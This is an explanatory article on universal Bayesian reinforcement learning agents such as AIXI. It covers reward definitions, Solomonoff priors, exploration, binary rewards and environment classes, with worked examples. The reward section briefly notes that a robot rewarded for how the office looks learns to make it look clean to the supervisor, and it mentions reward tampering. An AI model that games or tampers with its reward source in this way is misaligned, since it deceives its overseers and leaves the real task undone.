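# Universal Bayesian reinforcement learning agents: how reward is defined and what the optimality results mean

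## What is a universal Bayesian reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that act, receive numerical rewards, and adjust their behaviour to collect more reward. A universal Bayesian reinforcement learning agent is an idealised agent of this kind that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings, only a prior probability for every world that a computer program could simulate. It revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule as experience comes in, and at each step it takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. The best-known example is AIXI. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it is fully defined, so one can prove theorems about how it behaves.

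The theory grew out of work on prediction. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a method for predicting how a sequence of symbols continues, which weighs all the programs that could have produced the symbols so far and favours the short ones. A year later Andrei Kolmogorov proposed the length of the shortest program as a measure of the information in an object. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action by combining it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of planning when the probabilities are known. The result was an agent whose actions change what it sees next. In that paper he called the model "AIξ" and reward "credit". His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) set out the theory at length under the name AIXI. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal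 Artificial Intelligence* by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), teaches the prerequisites more gently than the 2005 book and adds the results of the twenty years in between.

### The interaction loop

The agent interacts with its environment in discrete time steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward could come from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Rewards can be very sparse. For example, a chess-playing agent might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. In the mathematics, the reward is a given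 number, wherever it comes from, and the only requirement is that it stay within fixed bounds, usually 0 and 1 after rescaling.

The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next percept from the history and the latest action. Policies and environments are nearly symmetric, except that only the agent has to maximise reward. Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every possible history, which is the product of the probabilities of the actions and percepts along it.

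Both rules may depend on the entire history, whereas most work in reinforcement learning assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines, is simpler still, because the reward depends only on the lever just pulled. A universal agent cannot rely on either assumption. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, considers an agent that lives for about $2^{32}$ steps and has about $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept. Almost nothing such an agent encounters will recur exactly, so it cannot learn by tallying what happened when it was last in the same state.

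### Value, lifetime and discounting

The agent maximises a sum of rewards, and over an endless life that sum may be infinite. One remedy is to fix a lifetime of $m$ steps and ignore everything after it. The other is to discount, which means multiplying later rewards by weights that shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. The commonest scheme is geometric, with a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the resulting quantity, the return, as

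$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots)$$

where the factor in front keeps the return between 0 and 1 when the rewards are. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the further ahead the agent looks. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the next 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the total weight, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 459 steps. The literature calls this number the effective horizon.

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, written $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$, is the expected return (or, with a fixed lifetime, the expected sum of remaining rewards) given the history so far. It is important that value covers the long run. As Hutter points out, an agent that maximised only its next reward would be a terrible chess player, even if the reward were refined by counting the pieces left on the board. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no uniquely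 optimal trade-off between near and distant rewards for tasks of unlimited length, so whoever specifies the agent has to choose a discounting scheme.

### Planning in a known environment

Hutter starts with an agent that knows its environment, then considers one that has only a list of candidate environments, and finally makes that list as long as possible.

If the agent knows the true environment, which the literature calls $\mu$, there is nothing to learn and the best policy is a matter of calculation. Take a fixed lifetime and begin at the last step. For every history that could have led there, pick the action with the highest expected reward. Now go back one step. Each action leads to certain percepts with known probabilities, and for each percept the best continuation is already in hand, so one averages over the percepts and picks the action with the highest average. Repeating this back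 to the present gives

$$V^{*}(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h a)\,\bigl[\,r + V^{*}(h a e)\,\bigr]$$

Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is an action, $e$ is a percept, $r$ is the reward contained in $e$, and $V^*$ is zero once the lifetime is over. The alternation of maximum and average is called expectimax. It resembles the minimax search of a chess program, but it averages over the environment's possible responses instead of using the opponent's best reply.

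With two actions and two percepts, planning ten steps ahead already involves about a million histories. The number is still finite, so a best policy exists. Hutter calls this agent AIμ and does not claim it is new. With a fixed lifetime, the agent behaves the same whether it chooses a complete policy at the outset or works out the best action afresh at every step, so it never has a reason to depart from its plan. This property carries over to everything below.

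### Averaging over unknown environments

Usually the agent does not know $\mu$. The Bayesian response is to list the candidates, which make up the environment class, and to give each candidate $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w(\nu)$. The mixture environment, written $\xi$, is their weighted average:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, \nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$$

The double bar means "the probability of these percepts if the agent takes these actions". The mixture takes actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to what the world will do, not to the agent's own choices. Since $\xi$ is itself an environment, the same expectimax calculation applies with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. The resulting policy is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected value under that prior.

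Learning happens through the weights. After a history $h$, the weight of a candidate is its prior weight times the probability it gave to the percepts received, divided by the probability the whole mixture gave to them:

$$w(\nu \mid h) = w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t} \parallel a_{<t})}$$

Suppose a slot machine pays out with probability 0.2 according to one candidate and 0.8 according to another, and their prior weights are 0.8 and 0.2. After one payout, multiplying each weight by the probability of a payout gives $0.8 \times 0.2$ and $0.2 \times 0.8$, both 0.16, so the candidates have equal weight. After a second payout, the normalized weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If a candidate makes definite predictions, its weight drops to zero at the first percept it gets wrong.

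The value of a policy in the mixture $\xi$ is its average value across the candidate environments, weighted by the current weights. A policy specifies how the agent will respond to future percepts, so this average already includes what the agent will do once it knows more. An agent that plans in $\xi$ therefore takes the value of information into account without a separate rule.

### When the agent tries an untested action

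For example, an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps might choose between two actions, L and R. Action L always gives a reward of 0.5. Action R gives a reward of 0 in world A and 1 in world B. The agent assigns prior weights of 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B.

On the next step alone, R looks bad: its expected reward is 0.2 against 0.5 for L. Playing L throughout earns $0.5m$. But L pays the same in both worlds, so an agent that plays it learns nothing and its weights stay where they are. One try of R settles the matter. If R pays 1, the agent is in world B and goes on playing R, for a total of $m$. If R pays 0, it is in world A and switches to L for the remaining $m-1$ steps, for a total of $0.5(m-1)$. The expected total is

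$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4$$

This exceeds $0.5m$ only when $m > 4$. Delaying the test does not help, because each step spent on L first lowers the expected total by 0.1, so the agent either tries R immediately or never tries it.

| Lifetime $m$ | L throughout | R once, then the better action | An agent told the world in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
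| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 60.0 |

The last column is the average reward an agent could expect if it were told which world it was in before it started. The last two columns always differ by 0.4, which is the reward the agent loses by having to find this out. It loses this reward only once, so the loss is negligible over a long enough life.

The agent tries R because the plan that begins with R has the higher expected value, not because it receives a separate reward for curiosity. Many practical algorithms instead give the agent a bonus for novel or unpredictable observations. Genewein and colleagues contrast these with AIXI, which explores only where it expects the information to be useful and stops when it is certain enough. Leike notes that an agent that seeks out percepts it cannot predict gets distracted by noise, because noise never becomes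 predictable however long the agent watches it. A reward-maximising planner places no value on noise that has no bearing on future reward.

The same reasoning can also lead the agent not to explore, and it may lose reward as a result. With geometric discounting in place of a fixed lifetime, always playing L has value 0.5 and trying R first has value $0.2 + 0.4\gamma$, so the agent explores only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. At $\gamma = 0.7$ it plays L forever. If its world is B, it then receives half the reward it could have had at every step, yet it is still Bayes-optimal. The prior matters as much as the horizon. With these payoffs, the agent explores only if the number of steps ahead exceeds the odds against world B, which are 4 to 1 at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the agent had given B a weight of 0.01, it would have needed more than 99 steps.

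### Weighing every program

Hutter's answer is to admit every environment that a computer program can generate, and to set the weights by the length of the program.

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, a fixed table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine when given a suitable program; an ordinary laptop would be one if it had unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine $U$ print it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record prints it. Choosing a different $U$ changes the complexity of every string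 by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other.

Solomonoff's prior is defined by running $U$ on random coin tosses instead of a chosen program. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so a 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance and each further bit halves it. The prior probability of a string is the probability that the output of $U$ begins with it, which is the sum of $2^{-\ell}$ over all the programs whose output does. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. It follows Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and Ockham's advice to prefer the simple ones.

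A short argument shows why the method predicts well. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. That program alone contributes $2^{-100}$ to the prior probability of every opening stretch of the sequence, so this probability never falls below $2^{-100}$. Each time the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, the prior probability of the sequence so far at least halves, which can happen at most 100 times. So even over an infinite sequence, there are at most 100 bits on which the method does no better than a coin toss.

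Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sequences in 1978. In Hutter's statement of it, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all time, are at most about 0.35 times the complexity of the true distribution, plus a constant. Because the total is finite, the differences shrink to zero. The result assumes only that a computer could calculate the true probabilities. These results concern prediction, where forecasts don't affect what comes next, so they don't automatically apply to an agent whose choices determine which data it sees.

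### The AIXI equation

To turn the predictor into an agent, give the machine a second input. A program $q$ now reads the agent's actions and writes out percepts, so each program is a simulated world. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole agent on one line. At step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Bigl[\,\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

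where $e_i$ is the percept at step $i$, $r_i$ the reward inside it, and $\ell(q)$ the length of program $q$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right, taking one complete history of actions, observations and rewards from step 1 to step $m$. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would return exactly those percepts in response to those actions, which gives the mixture's probability for that history. The square bracket holds the reward still to come in that history. Everything to the left is the expectimax calculation again, which works back from step $m$ to step $k$, averaging over possible percepts and taking the maximum over available actions. "Arg max" means that the result is the action with the highest total, rather than the total itself.

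The equation works without a separate learning rule. The last sum excludes any program that would have produced percepts different from those observed up to step $k-1$, and the remaining programs keep their original weights. Rescaling those weights to add up to one would divide every action's total by the same number, so it would not change which action has the highest total. Chance needs no special treatment either, because a noisy world behaves like a mixture of many deterministic ones.

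Leike's thesis gives an equivalent definition that is closer to the mixture above. It defines AIXI as the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value. Each environment has a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Kolmogorov complexity. Some environments in this class assign probabilities that add up to less than one, as if the interaction might break off. Kim and Lee use the name AIXI more broadly, for the optimal policy for any countable class in which every environment has positive weight.

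The one-line version leaves open the sets of possible actions and percepts, the machine $U$, and the lifetime $m$. Once these are fixed, the equation determines every action AIXI takes, apart from ties. An algorithm trying to compute an action can only produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right one, and there is no signal to show when it has settled.

The two-world case is a simple case of this equation. Suppose that after some history only two programs are still consistent with it, one of 10 bits that simulates world A and one of 12 bits that simulates world B. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of 4 to 1, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. AIXI will try action R if it has more than four steps left. If the program for world B were 20 bits longer than the program for world A instead of two, the odds against world B would be about a million to one,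 and AIXI would try R only if it had more than about a million steps left.

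## What is the reward, and who supplies it?

The AIXI equation adds up rewards but does not specify what earns them. AIXI's behavior therefore depends on where the rewards come from. Writers use the word "reward" for three different things in this context.

### Three things called reward

Suppose a robot cleans an office, and every hour a supervisor checks the office and, if it looks clean, presses a button that sends the robot a 1. "Reward" might mean the number the robot receives. It might also mean a score that the robot's software computes from its own records, such as 1 whenever the latest camera image shows no litter. Or it might mean a value set by the actual state of the floor, 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is not, whether or not anyone looks. These usually agree. But if litter has blown behind a cabinet, out of view of both the camera and the supervisor, the received number and the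 camera score are both 1 although the floor is dirty. If the supervisor forgets to press the button, the robot receives a 0 for a clean floor.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines the reward as a number the agent receives, the real-valued part of each percept. Hutter starts from the same definition in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but he also writes the reward as $r(x_k)$, a function of the whole input $x_k$. In his set-up this function only picks out the part of the input that carries the reward, but the same notation could stand for a rule that computes a reward from the observation. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and formulates a general class of utility functions for agents that plan over whole histories.

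Genewein and colleagues treat the reward function as part of the environment, along with the environment's dynamics. The function assigns a number to each combination of an action and a change in the environment's state. The agent does not know this function and receives only a reward signal, which gives it partial information about the task.

This description fits the received-number definition as long as the environment evaluates the function correctly and passes the result to the agent. This condition matters because the theorems about AIXI concern the number the agent receives. Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI's optimality covers all tasks that a computable reward function can describe. That includes keeping the floor clean only if the number the robot receives depends on the floor itself. If it depends on what the supervisor can see, the robot's task is to make the office look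 clean to the supervisor. (Exploiting such a gap by interfering with the source of the rewards is called reward tampering, which a later section covers.) It is also hard to give AIXI a function of the world's state directly, because its candidate programs don't share a description of the world. One program may track the position of every object in the office, while another only reproduces patterns of pixels and contains nothing that corresponds to a floor.

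### Learning what earns reward

AIXI has to infer the reward rule because it isn't given one. Each program in its mixture outputs both observations and rewards, so each combines a hypothesis about how the world behaves with one about what earns reward. In Hutter's equation, a wrong reward eliminates a program just as a wrong observation does. The preference for short programs applies to reward rules too.

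For example, suppose an agent has a left and a right button, each with a lamp above it, and one lamp lights up at every step. Only two programs are still consistent with the agent's history, and both predict the lamps correctly. The 10-bit program always rewards the left button, and the 13-bit program rewards the button under the lit lamp. For 20 steps the left lamp lights up, and the agent presses the left button and receives a 1. Both programs predicted this, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter one, or probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11. At step 21 the right lamp lights up. Pressing either button will now show which program is right, so the agent presses the left one, which has the higher expected reward. If it receives a 0, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the agent follows the lamps from then on.

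The first 20 rewards did not distinguish the two rules, so a supervisor who wanted to teach the lamp rule should have switched lamps earlier. When the programs that fit the past rewards disagree about a new situation, the agent relies on its prior. The same is true of the cleaning robot. "Reward if the floor is clean" and "reward if the floor looks clean to the supervisor" fit the same history until they give different rewards. When that happens, the supervisor rewards the robot according to how the floor looks, so the evidence favours the second rule.

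### Writing tasks as rewards

To support the claim that AIXI is universal, Hutter translated four standard kinds of problem into the interaction loop. For each one, he chose what the actions stand for and what earns reward.

| Task | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a sequence of bits | A guess at the next bit | None | 1 if the guess is right, otherwise 0 |
| Playing a game | A move | The opponent's reply | 0 until the end, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss |
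| Minimising a function $f$ | An input $y$ to try | The value $f(y)$, or nothing | $-f(y)$ |
| Learning from examples | An answer | A solved example or a new question | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |

In sequence prediction, the agent needs no observation because it can work out the true bit from its guess and the reward. If it guessed 1 and received a reward of 0, the bit was 0. An agent that knows the true probabilities maximises its reward by always guessing the likelier bit, as a dedicated predictor would.

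The equivalence is less clear for AIXI. For an agent that looks one step ahead and predicts a computable sequence without randomness, Hutter could prove only that the number of errors is at most on the order of $2^K$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence. If $K$ is 20 bits, this bound is about a million errors, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes on the order of 20. The bounds differ because each error by the predictor removes at least half of the programs' remaining weight, while the proof for the agent guarantees only that each error removes at least one program. Hutter suspected that a bound proportional to $K$ also holds for AIXI, but he had only weak arguments for it.

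A single game gives the agent only one informative reward, which comes too late to help in that game, so the agent has to play many. Hutter counts an illegal move as an immediate loss, which provides feedback sooner. He expects AIXI to learn the legal moves first, then the losing positions, then the positions that lead to them, and to win some games by luck before it works out the goal. He argues this informally and does not prove it. Where such learning would take too long, he suggests that a teacher reward individual moves and count roughly the better half as good, because a yes-or-no reward carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.08 bits when one answer comes up once in a hundred times.

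An agent that learns from examples gets most of its information from the examples rather than the reward. Suppose the agent has to learn which properties belong to which objects, and a full description of this relation takes 1,000 bits. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit, so learning from rewards alone would take at least about 1,000 of them. If the environment also provides solved examples, the short programs that predict those examples will already contain the relation. The agent then needs rewards only to learn to answer questions with it, which takes few bits however complicated the relation is. Hutter again presents this as plausible but does not prove it.

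### A worked case: minimising an unknown function

Function minimisation covers tasks such as finding the cheapest way to build a car. Hutter's smallest example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and the function gives each a value from 1 to 4. There are 16 such functions, all equally likely. The reward for trying an input is minus its value.

At the first step both inputs have an expected value of 2.5, so the agent may as well try input 0. Say the value turns out to be 2. An agent that maximises only its next reward will now choose input 0 forever, because the expected value of input 1 is still 2.5. An agent that plans further ahead compares totals. With $n$ guesses left, staying with input 0 earns $-2n$. Trying input 1 earns $-2.5$ on average. With probability ¼ it reveals a value of 1, and otherwise the agent can go back to 2, so each later guess earns $-1.75$ on average. The expected total is

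$$-2.5 - 1.75\,(n-1) = -0.75 - 1.75\,n$$

which is better than $-2n$ when $n$ is greater than 3. The table gives the totals for all four possible first values with ten guesses left.

| Value found at input 0 | Stay with input 0 | Try input 1, then use the better input | Agent that looks one step ahead | Agent that plans all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −11.5 | Stays | Stays |
| 2 | −20 | −18.25 | Stays | Tries input 1 |
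| 3 | −30 | −22.75 | Tries input 1 | Tries input 1 |
| 4 | −40 | −25 | Tries input 1 | Tries input 1 |

AIXI would start from a different prior, with more weight on simple functions, and would also have to learn that the reward is minus the function value. Hutter reports a proof that a universal agent built specifically for function minimisation tries every input if there are finitely many inputs and its horizon is long enough.

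The result also depends on which guesses count toward the reward. Here they all do. If the agent instead received 0 for every guess but the last, and minus the function value for that one, trying input 1 earlier would not lower its total reward. After finding a 2, it would therefore try input 1 whenever it had at least two guesses left. The agent would need to receive the function values as observations, because it could no longer infer them from the rewards. Hutter notes that such differences between settings are subtle and important. The formalism accepts either reward, so whoever sets the task chooses between them.

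### Which rewards are allowed

Leike and Hutter assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and that the discount weights are non-negative and have a finite sum. Since the reward is part of the percept, it can take only finitely many values. Under these assumptions, a best policy exists for every environment AIXI considers and for the mixture of those environments.

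If there were infinitely many actions and action $n$ gave a reward of $1 - 1/n$, every action would have a better one, so no policy would be best. If rewards had no upper limit, a lottery could give a reward of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for every $n$, and its expected reward would be infinite. If the weights on rewards at each step did not have a finite sum, a reward of 1 at every step and a reward of 1 at every second step could both add up to infinity, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the first. The finite sum also limits how much the distant future can matter. If two policies agree for the first $k$ steps, their values differ by at most the share of the total weight that falls after step $k$.

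The rewards in the worked case are negative, so they need rescaling to fit these limits. The formula $(4 - f(y))/3$ turns function values of 1 to 4 into rewards of 1 down to 0 and leaves every choice in the table the same. But shifting the scale can change the agent's choices if the interaction might end early, as the next section explains.

### Are two reward values enough?

The reward can be as coarse as 0 or 1. Catt (2022) studied Bayesian agents with such rewards in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis at the Australian National University. According to the abstract, an agent with a binary reward space "can learn just as well" as one with an arbitrary reward space, and the choice does not affect its limiting performance, but the theorems in the thesis are more qualified.

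One way to convert a reward $r$ into a single bit is to send a 1 with probability $r$ and a 0 otherwise. This keeps the expected reward at that step the same, but the bit carries less information than the original number. Catt proved that no conversion to single bits preserves the value of every policy in every environment. In his counterexample, the possible rewards are 0, ½ and 1, and the first reward determines everything that follows. After a 0, all later rewards are 1. After a ½, each later reward is 1 with probability ⅔, and after a 1, each is 1 with probability ⅓. A single bit can distinguish only two of these three cases, so two histories with different values become identical.

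Exact conversion is possible if neither the environment's behavior nor the agent's policy depends on past rewards. Markov decision processes meet the condition on the environment, and so do partially observable ones, in which the agent sees only part of the current state.

Catt proved that the universal agent's mixture environment stays "dominant" after conversion to binary rewards. For every environment in the class, the mixture assigns each history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the environment assigns it. Dominance makes the mixture's predictions converge to the truth. The agent therefore still predicts correctly eventually, but it may not get as much reward, because reward also depends on which actions it tries. Learning can also be slower. If one lever always gives a reward of 0.5 and another always gives 0.6, a single pull of each shows which is better. If they instead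 give 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, and 0 otherwise, each lever's average over 100 pulls still has a standard error of about 0.05, half the difference between the two probabilities.

Catt also considered sending the reward as a binary number, one digit per step. This can preserve the full reward if there are enough digits, but it requires different discount weights. With equal weights, the digits of 011 add up to 2 and those of 100 to only 1, although 100 is the larger number. Halving the weight with each digit gives totals of 0.75 and 1, which are in the right order.

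### Where the number comes from

These definitions don't depend on whether a person, a sensor or nature produces the reward. Hutter mostly had people in mind. He wrote that humans would eventually be the agent's environment and would want to "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But he also discussed rewards without a supervisor, such as the internal rewards of animals, which are tied to the condition of their organs.

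A robot that receives rewards only for its task also has a reason to look after itself, because a malfunction lowers its later rewards. But it may not learn this in time, because it can work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, without any earlier drop in reward to warn it. Hutter concluded that a robot needs some built-in abilities and cannot learn everything from reward.

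In an online exchange in 2014, a critic argued that leaving the source of reward open avoids the hardest part of the problem. The critic was responding to a defender of AIXI who had used it as an example of how simple intelligence is. Turning each state of the world into a single number did not look simple to the critic. The defender answered that AIXI doesn't do this, because it receives the reward as part of its input, and that in AIXI's design a human operator supplies it. The critic objected that this only moved the hard part to the operator, whose job was important because a superintelligent agent whose goals were off by a few bits could be catastrophic. The defender held that intelligence and goals are separate problems, and that a method for pursuing goals in any domain can be simple even if the goals are not. The critic granted that such a method could be simple but doubted that a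 simple one deserved to be called intelligent.

The two were partly talking about different things, since the critic meant a function of the state of the world and the defender meant the number in the percept. If reward is the number in the percept, the defender is right that AIXI needs no conversion rule. But the agent still has to learn a complicated goal as part of its environment, and the operator has to provide the supervision. If the operator's rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, conveying it through yes-or-no rewards alone takes at least about 1,000 steps, and the operator has to judge correctly each time. Solved examples can reduce the number of rewards needed, but someone has to provide them.

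One advantage of this arrangement is that the operator never has to write the rule down. One of Hutter's examples is an agent that produces paintings for a particular person to like. No one could program that person's taste without scanning their brain, but the person can still give each painting a numerical score.

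## Which worlds does the agent consider possible?

AIXI can come to believe in an environment only if its prior gives that environment positive weight. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so a weight that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. The environment class is therefore the theory's main assumption about the world. AIXI's class is the set of lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures.

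### The definition, word by word

"Conditional" means that an environment takes the agent's actions as given and assigns probabilities only to percepts. "Chronological" means that percepts, including rewards, cannot depend on later actions. If two sequences of actions agree for the first ten steps, the environment must assign the first ten percepts the same probabilities under both.

In a "semimeasure" $\nu$, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1, whereas in an ordinary probability measure they add up to exactly 1. The shortfall after a history $h$ and an action $a$ is the semimeasure loss:

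$$L_\nu(ha) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid ha) \ge 0$$

For example, an environment might give one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept 0.3, which leaves a loss of 0.2.

A probability is "lower semicomputable" if a program can approximate it from below. Each estimate is a guaranteed minimum, but there may be no way to compute a guaranteed maximum that closes in on the true value. Suppose an environment tosses a fair coin. On heads it sends a percept at once. On tails it first runs some other program, and it sends the percept only if that program halts. The estimate of the percept's probability starts at 0, soon reaches 0.5, and rises to 1 if the other program halts. While that program is still running, nobody can be sure that 0.5 is the final value.

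The condition applies to the probabilities of whole sequences of percepts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that requiring it of each next-percept probability would be stricter. A next-percept probability is a ratio of two sequence probabilities, and a better estimate of the denominator can lower the ratio. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also notes that every chronological semimeasure is a product of next-percept probabilities, but that these factors seemingly need not be lower semicomputable themselves.

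### Why the class includes leaky environments

Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the environments whose probabilities add up to 1, though admitting only those would be tidier. For any program $p$, we can build an environment that runs $p$ at the first step and sends percepts only after $p$ halts. This environment is a proper probability measure if $p$ halts, but if $p$ never halts, no percept ever arrives and all the probability is missing. An algorithm that could tell the two cases apart would solve the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

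An algorithm also cannot avoid the sorting by listing proper measures directly, with at least one program for each computable measure and no leaky ones. Given such a list, one could compute the mixture of everything on it to any accuracy, then build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.6. Such a bit always exists, and an approximate calculation is enough to find it. The resulting sequence is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 must be on the list. If that measure has a weight of, say, 1/1,000, the mixture gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 1/1,000. But after 14 bits the mixture's probability is at most $0.6^{14}$, or about 0.0008, which is a contradiction.

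The argument does not apply to the larger class. This class is easy to list because it includes every program that could simulate an environment. Its mixture can be approximated only from below, so nobody can compute which bit the mixture makes unlikely. The mixture also belongs to the class, since the class allows probabilities that sum to less than one.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare two ways of repairing Solomonoff's predictor. One keeps only the programs that produce output forever. This gives a probability measure up to a constant factor, but no algorithm can approximate it, even with guesses that eventually settle on the right value. The other, Solomonoff normalisation, rescales the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, turning 0.5 and 0.3 into 0.625 and 0.375. An algorithm can approximate the normalised predictor with guesses that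 eventually settle on the right value, but not with estimates that only rise. Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must at least be approximable in the limit to guide practical research, and the first repair doesn't meet that requirement.

### How much the class leaves out

Leike and Hutter call the assumption that the true environment belongs to the class "rather weak". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* offers a physical argument for it. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories, and a system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information and change state only finitely often per second. Genewein and colleagues base the same claim on the conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call this conjecture widely accepted but not undisputed, since the physicist Roger Penrose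 has proposed that consciousness may require new physics, potentially beyond computation. However, AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains AIXI lies outside the class.

### What narrower classes buy

The size of the class limits what anyone can prove about all of its members. Hutter illustrates this with environments in which one action is right and every other action is wrong. A lock with a million combinations works this way. Specifying the right combination takes only about 20 bits, so each of these environments is simple. But whatever order an agent tries the combinations in, one comes last, and in the environment where that one is right, the agent fails 999,999 times. So low complexity alone guarantees an agent very little, and useful guarantees require environments with more structure.

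Most reinforcement learning starts from such structure, and Hutter defined further classes in the hope of proving bounds for them.

| Class | What it requires | What the restriction buys |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | The reward depends only on the latest action | The agent can repeat any action under the same conditions |
| Markov decision process | The next percept depends only on the latest observation and action | The agent can plan without the rest of the history |
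| Stationary | The rule stays the same over time | Old data remain valid |
| Ergodic | Every policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time | No mistake is permanent |
| Factorisable | Life divides into independent episodes | The agent need not plan past the current episode |
| Uniform | Predictions for untried actions improve along with those for the actions taken | The share of wrong decisions goes to zero, for a bounded horizon |
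| Passive | The agent's actions don't affect the sequence it has to predict | Bounds for prediction apply |

The Markov assumption makes planning much easier. An efficient algorithm can find the best policy in a known Markov decision process, whereas planning is undecidable in general when part of the state is hidden. But the assumption also excludes many environments. For example, an opponent who learns during a game responds to the whole history, so an agent facing one is not in a Markov decision process. Even if the true environment is Markov, an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in faces a mixture that is not Markov, as *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* notes. Older history still matters because it is evidence about which environment the agent is in.

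Allowing hidden states restores most of the excluded worlds. A model with infinitely many states can represent any environment by treating each complete history as a state, so the only remaining restriction is that the number of states must be finite.

Ergodicity is a different kind of assumption, about what the agent can undo. A world where a robot can drive between two rooms or stay where it is is not ergodic, because a robot that always stays never reaches the other room. The world is still "weakly communicating", which requires only that some policy leads from each room to the other. If the robot can also fall down a staircase that it cannot climb, the world contains a trap and meets neither condition. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies* proves that there is a single policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every ergodic Markov decision process. No policy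 achieves this across AIXI's full class.

Hutter's class of factorisable environments fits repeated games. If each game of chess is independent of the others, any horizon longer than a game leads to the same moves. Even two slot machines can violate the uniform condition, because pulling one may reveal nothing about the other. Hutter conceded that some environments of practical interest are not uniform. He also defined looser classes, though he could prove less as the conditions loosened. These include "forgetful" environments, in which early events eventually stop mattering, and "farsighted" ones, in which the best action eventually stops changing as the horizon grows.

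### Missing probability as a chance of death

An agent that compares policies has to put some value on the futures that would have received a semimeasure's missing probability. The interpretation of semimeasures doesn't affect the results in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where Leike and Hutter describe them as "primarily a technical trick" and write that "nothing hinges on the interpretation".

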